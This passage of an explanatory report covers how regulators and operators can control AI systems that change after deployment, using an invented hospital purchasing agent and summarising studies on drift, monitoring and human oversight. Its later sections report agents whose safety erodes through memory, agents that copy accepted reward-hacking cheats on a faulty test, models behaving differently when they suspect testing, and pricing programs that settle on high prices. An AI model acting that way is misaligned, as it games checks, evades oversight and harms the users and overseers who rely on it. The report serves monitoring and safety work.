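The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. Suppose one change to the purchasing agent cuts a ward's saline reserve from ten days to eight, and another moves the ward's orders to a cheaper supplier that delivers in nine days instead of five. Either change is safe alone, but together they leave the ward without saline for a day.

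An authorised plan has legal force, unlike FDA's guidance. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face an injunction or seizure of its devices.

### Fibresolve, a device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe how Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, used the plan to produce a second version. Some of them work for Imvaria.

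The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can forcefully breathe out). The software then combines the two networks' results. If the breathing measurement is missing, it uses the first version.

The new version had to meet the same pass marks as the original. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, had to be reliably above 30%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears, had to be reliably above 80%. It also had to show that it was not much worse than the first version on either measure:

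$$\text{lower confidence bound of } (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) > -0.10$$

Imvaria ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 with the disease, the first version detected 34 and the second 37. Of the 217 without it, the first cleared 188 and the second 191. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals lie well above −10, so the new version passed.

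These results are good evidence that the update did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped, since both intervals include zero. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. A slightly worse version can also pass the test. That is tolerable once, but a manufacturer that compared each version only with the previous one could lose a few points with each update. Comparing every version with the original prevents these losses from adding up.

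Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but developers who know how the first version did on those patients may fit later versions to them, even unintentionally. Imvaria reduced this risk by training the second version on different patients. Still, a tenth version tested on the same 300 people would deserve more suspicion.

Apple too has a change plan, for its watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the plan defines a "region of potential changes" to the algorithms and a protocol for testing them. The same article quotes a complaint that it is hard to find out which devices have plans and what the plans contain.

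### Devices that learn while in use

Imvaria designed, trained and tested Fibresolve's second version before any doctor used it. A device that learns continuously would instead update itself using data from the patients it is used on. FDA allows for this in principle. At the webinar, an official confirmed that the guidance covers devices whose software changes the model automatically. FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on such updates and discuss them with the agency before submitting an application.

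The public record contains no clear case of FDA authorising a device that continues to learn from patients in use. By June 2026 FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes marketed devices as "generally locked". There may be exceptions, since little information about change plans is public. As of late 2026, it appears that continuous learning is legally possible but that manufacturers have yet to make it an ordinary product.

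Manufacturers have good reason to hesitate. A protocol like Fibresolve's relies on patients whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed, usually by examining lung tissue. A device in a clinic receives scans immediately, but the confirmed diagnosis may come months later or never.

### How the EU AI Act treats change

The EU AI Act applies across sectors, and its definition of an AI system mentions self-adaptation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the definition, which describes a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, as the European Commission confirmed in guidelines in February 2025. A model that stays fixed after deployment and one that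 learns every night can therefore both be AI systems, and learning alone does not put a system in a stricter category.

The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mostly safety-related parts of regulated products or systems for use in one of eight areas, such as education and justice. The purchasing agent is clearly an AI system, but hospital purchasing is not one of the eight areas. The agent is therefore probably not high-risk, in which case the Act's rules on later changes would not apply to it.

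A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

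That resembles an FDA change plan, but nobody outside the company may see it. Outside regulated products, most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a provider can decide which changes to allow and then assess its own decision. The provider must document how the system will stay compliant as it changes, but the Act doesn't require a separate protocol with criteria for passing and a rule for rejecting changes. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the FDA plan.

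Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The purchasing agent could easily create such a loop. Suppose a supplier delivers late twice and the agent stops using it. The supplier then fixes its warehouse, but the agent places no more orders there and so gets no record of the improvement. The next month's retraining data contain two late deliveries and no prompt ones, and the new model is even less likely to choose the supplier. One remedy is to keep sending the supplier a few orders that the wards don't need urgently.

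In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). If a system in the listed areas is already on the market by 2 December 2027, the rules apply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. However, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

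This exemption doesn't suit learning systems well. The definition of a substantial modification depends on which changes were planned in the first conformity assessment, and an older system never had one. On a literal reading, none of its changes were planned, so the first one that affected compliance would bring the whole system under the Act. A provider could avoid this by freezing the system or by claiming that every change is minor.

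Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which would help, but Afdideh and colleagues still found the term ambiguous in October 2026. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most AI agents. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The purchasing agent's monthly retraining would fall far below that. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to make a change, which is a poor indicator of how much behaviour changed.

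A deeper problem, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and AI agents break both assumptions. Lawmakers did consider learning systems in Article 43(4), but it only helps if the provider can say in advance what the system will learn. That is easier for a scan classifier than for an agent that writes its own routines.

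### Updates to cars and learning in aircraft

Cars receive software updates too often for an authority to examine each one. UN Regulation No. 156, which countries adopted in 2020 and the EU now applies to all new cars, instead has an authority inspect the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certify it for up to three years. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects anything that an authority approved in the vehicle and, if it does, get the approval extended. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state.

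A certified process, unlike an FDA plan, can handle changes that nobody foresaw. Its weakness is that the manufacturer decides which updates matter. The regulation is also written for updates that arrive as a new version of the software or its settings. A car that adjusted its own braking as it drove would change without one, so ten thousand such cars could carry the same approved version number and each behave slightly differently.

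The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval, so it excludes learning in flight. EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules, published in November 2025, grew out of that work. An aircraft maker can still collect data from flights and train a better model on the ground, but must then treat the new model as a change to an approved design.

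Freezing a system between approvals does fairly little harm in aviation. A fleet still collects plenty of data, and passengers lose little if an improvement arrives next year instead of tonight. Freezing also keeps an aircraft from learning something wrong in mid-flight, when it can't stop safely. Freezing is harder to justify for the purchasing agent, because its suppliers and prices change every week and a clerk can take over its orders if it goes wrong.

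### Tests that change with the system

A change plan depends on its tests, and tests go out of date too. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that the tests for a self-adapting system must also adapt, or they may no longer cover its behaviour.

They describe a test as a pair, an environment $E$ and a goal $\gamma$. For the purchasing agent, the environment might be a two-week closure at the main saline supplier, and the goal that no ward runs out. A system $S$ can handle a set of tests $\mathcal{A}$ if

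$$S \otimes E \models \gamma \quad \text{for every } (E, \gamma) \in \mathcal{A}$$

which means that $S$, working in each environment, meets the goal paired with it. A later version is at least as adaptive as an earlier one if it can handle every set of tests that the earlier one could. Gabor and colleagues call a system self-adaptive only if its successive versions all meet this standard. Real systems often don't. The evolved coding agents that Wang and colleagues examined had all stopped solving some tasks that their originals could solve, so the definition is more useful as a requirement than as a description.

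The formula also shows that a fixed set of tests covers nothing outside $\mathcal{A}$. If people keep or discard systems according to their results on $\mathcal{A}$, the systems they keep will also tend to fit the peculiarities of $\mathcal{A}$. For example, if the supplier always closes in January in the tests, an agent can pass by stocking up every December, but the wards will run out of supplies if the supplier closes in June.

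Gabor and colleagues propose scenario coevolution, in which developers keep a pool of test scenarios that evolves in competition with the system. Testing finds situations that the system handles badly, the system improves, and the cycle repeats. People can add scenarios by hand, and software can generate them. In the saline example, one new scenario would move the closure to June, and a later one would close two suppliers at once.

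Changing the tests makes scores harder to compare, since a new version may score lower only because the scenarios got harder. The hospital group can still compare the old and new versions by running both on every scenario, including the ones it wrote years ago. It should also deny the agent access to the scenario pool, so that the agent cannot make its own tests easier.

### A change plan for the purchasing agent

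The hospital group might adopt this plan. All the details and figures are invented.

| Change | Test | Pass marks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve level for a product, between 7 and 21 days | Software replays the past year's demand | No critical shortage; cost at most 1% above both the current and the original version | The current level stays |
| Routine that changes the quantity, delivery date or choice of approved supplier | The same replay, every scenario in the pool, then 50 real orders that a clerk checks before they go out | As above; every scenario passed; at least 49 of the 50 orders correct | The routine stays off, and the failure becomes a new scenario |
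| Monthly retrained model | The same replay and scenarios, then two weeks beside the current model without placing orders | As above; no more orders just below €10,000 than the current model would place | The current model stays |
| Anything else, including new tools, new products and changes to this plan | None under this plan | None | Managers treat it as a new application |

Software can apply a new reserve level by itself, but a member of staff must release each new routine and model.

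The cost limit compares the new version with the original as well as the current one. If the plan allowed a 1% rise in cost over the current version alone, twelve monthly updates could raise costs by

$$1.01^{12} - 1 \approx 12.7\%$$

without failing once.

*AEGIS*, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built to manage updates to medical AI, also compares each update with both the original model and a fixed minimum. In a trial with a model that predicts sepsis, one update had a sensitivity of 0.702. That was above the minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the original model, more than the permitted 0.015, so the software sent the update to doctors for review. Such decisions depend heavily on the thresholds people choose. Two rounds later, AEGIS approved an update that raised sensitivity to 0.824 but cut specificity from the original 0.933 to 0.856. False alarms among patients without sepsis would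 have more than doubled, but the minimum for specificity was only 0.60. Afdideh and colleagues chose these thresholds for illustration, and a hospital would have to set its own.

The plan includes 50 checked orders because short trials prove little. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that repairs its own procedures in much the way the plan requires. When a step keeps failing, the agent finds the faulty procedure and a language model drafts a correction. The software scores the draft and rejects it if it breaks a fixed rule. It then runs the draft up to eight times in a sealed environment, and at least 80% of those runs must succeed.

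With eight runs, that means seven successes. A procedure that fails one time in ten would get through about 81% of the time:

$$0.9^8 + 8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.81$$

Under the purchasing agent's plan, which allows one mistake in 50, the same procedure would pass only about 3% of the time. The longer trial delays a good routine by perhaps a week.

Hakim and colleagues report that, in their recurring-failure tests, the repairs stopped the same faults from coming back, while two other agents without such repairs still failed on 72–100% of the held-out tasks. The gate accepted every repair it considered in the 27 main runs, which suggests the drafts were good but is little evidence of whether the gate would stop a bad one. A separate stress test provides better evidence, because the software held back all six changes that affected access rights until a person could review them.

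The replay has weaknesses too. It covers six hospitals for a year, or 312 hospital-weeks. By a standard rule for estimating the risk of events that haven't happened yet, a routine that gets through all of them without a critical shortage could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 312, or three shortages a year across the six hospitals. The real uncertainty is larger, because the rule assumes the weeks are independent and a bad winter affects all six hospitals at once. Suppliers in the replay also deliver exactly as they did last year, however much the new routine orders, so it would miss the problem in the earlier catheter example, where larger orders lengthened the supplier's queue.

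### A change that passes every test

Suppose the agent now writes a routine that orders a cheaper equivalent catheter from another approved supplier whenever the usual one is delayed. In the replay, costs fall by 6% and no ward runs short. The routine also passes every scenario in the pool. The clerk checks the 50 trial orders and finds that all have the right quantities, prices and delivery addresses.

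The hospital group should still refuse it, because the test results, though accurate, don't address the main risk. Some of the cheaper catheters contain latex, which can cause a dangerous reaction in allergic patients. The stock system doesn't distinguish these from latex-free ones, so the replay counts a shelf of latex catheters as a full shelf. Scenario coevolution wouldn't have found the problem either, because no scenario built from those records can include an allergy.

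Anyone applying the plan can refuse this routine without having to think of latex, because the plan covers routines that change quantity, delivery date or supplier, and this one also changes the product. FDA's hypothetical examples, which Innolitics reproduces, work the same way. In one, a manufacturer has a plan for improving software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. It retrains the software to find collapsed lungs as well, and the new function is just as sensitive as the old one. The manufacturer still needs a new authorisation, because the plan did not include finding collapsed lungs. In another, the plan includes the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new authorisation.

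Checking whether a change falls within the plan should therefore come before testing it, so that a 6% saving doesn't influence the answer. Software can do part of this check by comparing which fields of an order a routine alters against the plan. It should also check the resulting orders, because a routine could change the product indirectly by picking a supplier that stocks only the latex version.

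If the usual catheters really are late, refusing a substitute may leave a ward without what it needs. A nurse who knows the patients can approve that one order, and the routine can wait until clinical staff have listed safe substitutes and somebody has recorded which stock items contain latex.

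## Monitoring adaptation during use

A change can pass every test in the change plan and still work out badly, because the tests replay last year's conditions, which may differ from this year's. Some changes, such as new reserve levels and the purchasing agent's notes, also take effect without a person releasing them. The hospital group therefore has to monitor the agent at work, mainly for drift, which means that the agent's behaviour gradually moves away from what people approved.

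### Inputs, behaviour, stored state and outcomes

In the invented example, the agent sometimes buys off contract, meaning from an approved supplier but not at the group's negotiated prices. If it starts doing so more often, the agent may have changed, or the contract suppliers may have run short, in which case any sensible buyer would go elsewhere.

To find out which, the group needs a record of the agent's inputs, such as prices, delivery times and demand on the wards. If the inputs look normal, it needs a record of the notes, routines and model version behind each order to find what changed. Outcomes such as shortages, total cost and expired stock show whether the change did harm. They matter most to the hospitals, but they appear late. A ward may run out of catheters months after the agent began ordering too few.

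Even good records can mislead. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant with memory through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies, such as ones that leaked private information, accumulated over the period, but they also accumulated for a version without memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company neared collapse, so anyone who monitored only the assistant with memory could have blamed its memory for unsafe replies that came from the change in the emails.

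Their solution is to save read-only copies of the agent's memory at intervals and ask the agent the same questions with each copy, and also with no memory. They blame the memory for an unsafe answer only if the agent answers safely without it and the unsafe content matches something in the memory. The hospital group could do much the same by giving the agent the same 40 past needs every month, in a copy of the stock system, and comparing its orders with those of the approved version. It should run each case several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

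*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that models often suspect they are being tested, so an agent might do better on the fixed questions than on real orders. The group should compare the agent's results on both and investigate any gap.

### Actual and observable drift

Tallam defines the total drift of an agent between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ as

$$D = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, d_\ell\!\left(z^{(\ell)}_{t_0}, z^{(\ell)}_{t_1}\right)$$

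where $z^{(\ell)}$ is the state of layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ measures how far that layer has moved and $\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's importance for safety. People see only part of this. If $x$ is the agent's whole state and $O(x)$ is the part that its logs, readable files and actions reveal, the observable drift is

$$D_{\text{obs}} = d_O\!\left(O(x_{t_0}), O(x_{t_1})\right)$$

The danger is that $D$ grows while $D_{\text{obs}}$ stays small. In practice nobody can calculate $D$ for an agent like the hospital group's, because there is no agreed way to measure how differently two sets of model weights affect safety. The definitions are still a useful reminder that a flat line on a monitoring screen is evidence only about $O(x)$.

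Tallam's experiment with restoring an agent's old self-description gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the hasty, decisive style of the edited description. The score was 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after the edit and a period of storing memories. Restoring the old text brought it down only to 5.4, so

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

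of the shift remained. Someone who monitored only the file would have measured no drift at all. The experiment used five tasks and one family of models, so the figure itself means little outside it.

The purchasing agent's monthly retraining could create the same gap, because it changes the weights but none of the readable files. The fixed questions help by adding behaviour to $O(x)$. The group has to keep asking them because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a one-time score misses causes that persist in stored state.

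### A cumulative-sum test

Small changes are hard to detect because weekly figures vary by chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent places 500 orders a week and 2% of them, or 10, are normally off contract. The true rate then rises to 3%, or an average of 15 a week. A manager who sees 15 in one week can't conclude much, since at the old rate about one week in twelve would have 15 or more.

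A cumulative-sum test adds up the small excesses. Each week, the group calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 12.5)$$

where $x_t$ is the number of off-contract orders that week. The reference value, 12.5, is halfway between the normal 10 and the 15 that the group wants to catch. The alarm goes off when $S$ reaches 15. At the old rate, the sum loses 2.5 in an average week and stays near zero. At the new rate, it gains 2.5 in an average week, so the alarm comes after about

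$$\frac{15}{15 - 12.5} = 6 \text{ weeks}$$

on average. One possible run looks like this:

| Week after the rise | Off-contract orders | Minus 12.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 17 | +4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 12 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 18 | +5.5 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 16 | +3.5 | 15.0 (alarm) |

No single week here looks alarming. A simpler rule that raised an alarm in any week with 20 or more off-contract orders would take about eight weeks on average to catch the same rise, and would give a false alarm about once in six years. The cumulative test's false alarms would be decades apart. Halving its alarm level to 7.5 would shorten the wait to three or four weeks but would produce a false alarm every two or three years. These estimates assume that orders go off contract independently, but one supplier's breakdown can push twenty orders off contract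 in a week, so the group should expect more false alarms.

The provider delivers a retrained model every month, but restarting the test each time with last month's average as the new baseline would make the test useless. Four weeks after the sudden rise to 3%, the sum has reached only about 10, and the restart sets it back to zero. The restart also raises the baseline to 15 orders a week and the reference value to 17.5, so the higher rate counts as normal.

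Slow drift is even harder to catch this way. Suppose the off-contract rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, which adds half an order to the weekly average. The reference value is 2.5 orders above the previous month's average, so the sum tends to fall by 2 a week. After two years, 4.4% of orders are off contract, more than twice the approved rate, and the test has flagged almost none of those months. With the original baseline, the sum would start to climb after five months and set off the alarm around the ninth, when the rate reached 2.9%.

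Sometimes the baseline should change, for instance when a large contract ends. A person should approve the new baseline and write down why, and the group should keep a second chart that still uses the original.

### Agents that became less safe through ordinary use

Monitoring is more urgent because ordinary use can make agents worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found safety problems with all four types of change.

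In the paper's clearest result, which concerns memory, a coding agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Although the model's weights had not changed, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Another experiment gave agents a history of past cases with ratings, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agents often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was plainly wrong. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to a patient with a gunshot wound. Across the models, agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, cut this to 51.4%.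 But Shao and colleagues wrote the 40 histories themselves, so the figures show how easily a misleading history can steer an agent but give little evidence of how often agents build up such histories.

Safety declined gradually in some cases and suddenly in another. When two models trained themselves for 200 steps, safety checks every ten steps showed a gradual decline. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then got sharply worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as a way to please customers. This result comes from only ten test questions in one simulation, but it is a reason to check often. The cumulative test can also detect sudden jumps, provided someone is counting the behavior that changes. If the purchasing agent's off-contract rate jumped to 10%, the test would trigger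 an alarm in the first week.

A change can also look harmless on inspection. Shao and colleagues let software improve a coding workflow, and the resulting workflow generated three answers and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the step that picked the best answer favoured more detailed ones, including more detailed harmful code. Agents that wrote and reused tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but this is weaker evidence of drift because there was no earlier version to compare them with.

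In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then measured how many harmful web tasks the agents carried out. Because a longer prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content, they also ran a control that replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
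|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So most of the harm came from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it records how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Their agents did not recover with further use. When they added records of refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also turned down more harmless ones. The purchasing agent's notes would probably have the same bias, since there is little to record about an order it rightly didn't place.

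These models are no longer current, but newer ones still have the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 growing amounts of routine developer notes, then asked them to run workflows that could expose passwords. Exposures became more common with more notes in all seven combinations of model and platform, though Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. No agent ever pointed out the problem. In a separate test with office assistants, memory caused violations on about 30–50% of questions for designs that searched widely through old material, and often on 10–20% for a design that used only recent material. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause trouble, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the percentages. That comparison suggests that the hospital group should let old notes expire.

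Agents can also lose useful skills, as Wang and colleagues' evolved coding agents did. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports such losses whether agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The fixed questions should therefore include routine orders that the agent has always handled well.

### Pricing programs that learn together

The hospital group can find all of these problems by watching its own agent closely enough, but this method doesn't work for problems caused by several systems adapting to one another. The best-studied example is pricing.

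Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms whose programs set prices by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each price in each situation. With two firms and 15 possible prices, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 of them. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$, the program updates one entry:

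$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just made and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the new experience counts, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The program tries random prices often at first, then less and less.

Without communicating, the pricing programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

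*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the high prices but casts doubt on the explanation that programs sustain them by punishing undercutting. The study trained 1,024 pairs of programs in a market where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. On average, pairs settled two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The study also reproduced the response to undercutting. But when one program was forced to *raise* its price, the other cut its own in 960 pairs, which does not fit the idea that price cuts are punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so the return to high prices is not specific to undercutting. A one-round undercut usually lost money, but the best possible deviation would have raised a program's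 profit by 17.5% on average, and prices stayed high because the programs never tried it.

The most important result for monitoring is that high prices depended on which pricing programs were paired. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and paired each with one from a different run. Prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. An inspector who tested one of these programs against an unfamiliar rival would therefore find little wrong with it.

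The main evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites as evidence of algorithmic collusion. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that margins rose after stations adopted it, but only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs were learning.

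The study has weaknesses, however. Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. They also could not see how the software worked, and it may have had little in common with the simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the simulated programs needed about a million rounds, whereas the German margins took a couple of years to rise. At one price change an hour, roughly the German average, a million rounds would take 114 years. The study is therefore decent evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but much weaker evidence that it does so in the way Calvano and colleagues describe.

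Legally, collusion generally requires an agreement, as *Learning to Charge More* explains, so programs that reach high prices without communicating usually break no law. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion. But buyers pay the high price whether or not the sellers collude. Monitoring margins across a whole market therefore seems more sensible than searching each program for a punishment strategy, though it requires a body with data from all the sellers, such as a competition authority.

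The purchasing agent is a buyer in such a market. If its approved suppliers all used learning programs, glove prices could rise at all of them while the agent kept choosing the cheapest offer and all its charts stayed flat. The group would notice only by comparing its prices with what hospitals elsewhere pay.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also change one another more directly, by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the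 faulty test anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, in which an automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

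Catching cheats did not reliably prevent later ones. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason is that the record shows agents how to cheat as well as suggesting that they may. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, so the cheat is the only example of code that passes, however it is labelled.

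Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked far better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

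These findings may not generalise far, because fourteen of the experiments used a single model and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Still, a model that seldom cheats alone can cheat nearly always when among other agents, so testing one agent alone may be a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

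Suppose the hospital group ran six copies of its purchasing agent, one per hospital, with a shared log of past orders. If one copy split an order and the payment system accepted it, the log would show the other five that splitting orders works and seems to be approved. The group should count split orders across all six copies and record which copies had read about splitting before doing it. It might also remove such orders from the log instead of just marking them as rejected, although Vaid has not tested whether removal works.

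### People as monitors

Most monitoring arrangements ultimately rely on a person to notice that something is wrong, and people do this badly when they have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers carry out flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation was consistently reliable had become much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently. A purchasing manager who monitors an agent while running a department also has other work, and is worse at noticing the agent's failures when it is usually dependable.

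People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists were misled, assessing 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were misled more often, with accuracy falling from 80% to 20%.

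Even a perfectly alert manager would struggle with the volume. Checking 500 orders a week at three minutes each takes 25 hours, and nearly all of the orders are fine. Speed can also be a problem. The X-15-3 broke up less than five minutes after launch, while ground controllers were following the flight. The purchasing agent could send a whole evening's orders in a few seconds, so a person can stop a bad batch only if the payment system holds it first.

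Software can do more of the monitoring, but it needs monitoring too if it adapts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own safety checks for AI agents. With two of the models used, an average of more than 20% of the checks it wrote had security vulnerabilities. A separate auditing step removed many of them. For programming tasks with one model, this step cut the share of faulty checks from 44.8% to 8.2%, as judged by another AI model.

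Many laws and policies still rely on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they do harm by giving people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot perform. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review both.

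This is a strong argument against treating a manager's approval of 500 orders a week as control. It is a weaker argument against having people investigate alarms, because someone who gets three suspicious cases a month, with the relevant notes and routines attached and an afternoon to look at them, has a much easier job than the volunteers or the radiologists did.

The hospital group can also follow Green's advice and measure whether its monitoring works. Each month it could slip 20 deliberately bad orders into the manager's queue, with the payment system set to block them, and count how many the manager stops. If the manager stops only four, the group should not treat the manager's signature as a safeguard.

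## Stopping, falling back and rolling back

When an alarm turns out to be real, the hospital group must stop its purchasing agent, switch to a fallback, or roll the agent back. A fallback is a simpler, trusted mode or controller that takes over the work. Rolling back means restoring an earlier approved version of some or all of the agent's changeable layers.

| Intervention | What it does | When it is safe | What it doesn't fix |
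|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the system's actions | Nothing bad happens while nobody acts | Actions already taken, and work that now goes undone |
| Fallback | Gives the work to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can cope from the present state | The fault in the adapting system |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version still suits present conditions, and every affected layer goes back with it | Actions already taken, and copies stored elsewhere |

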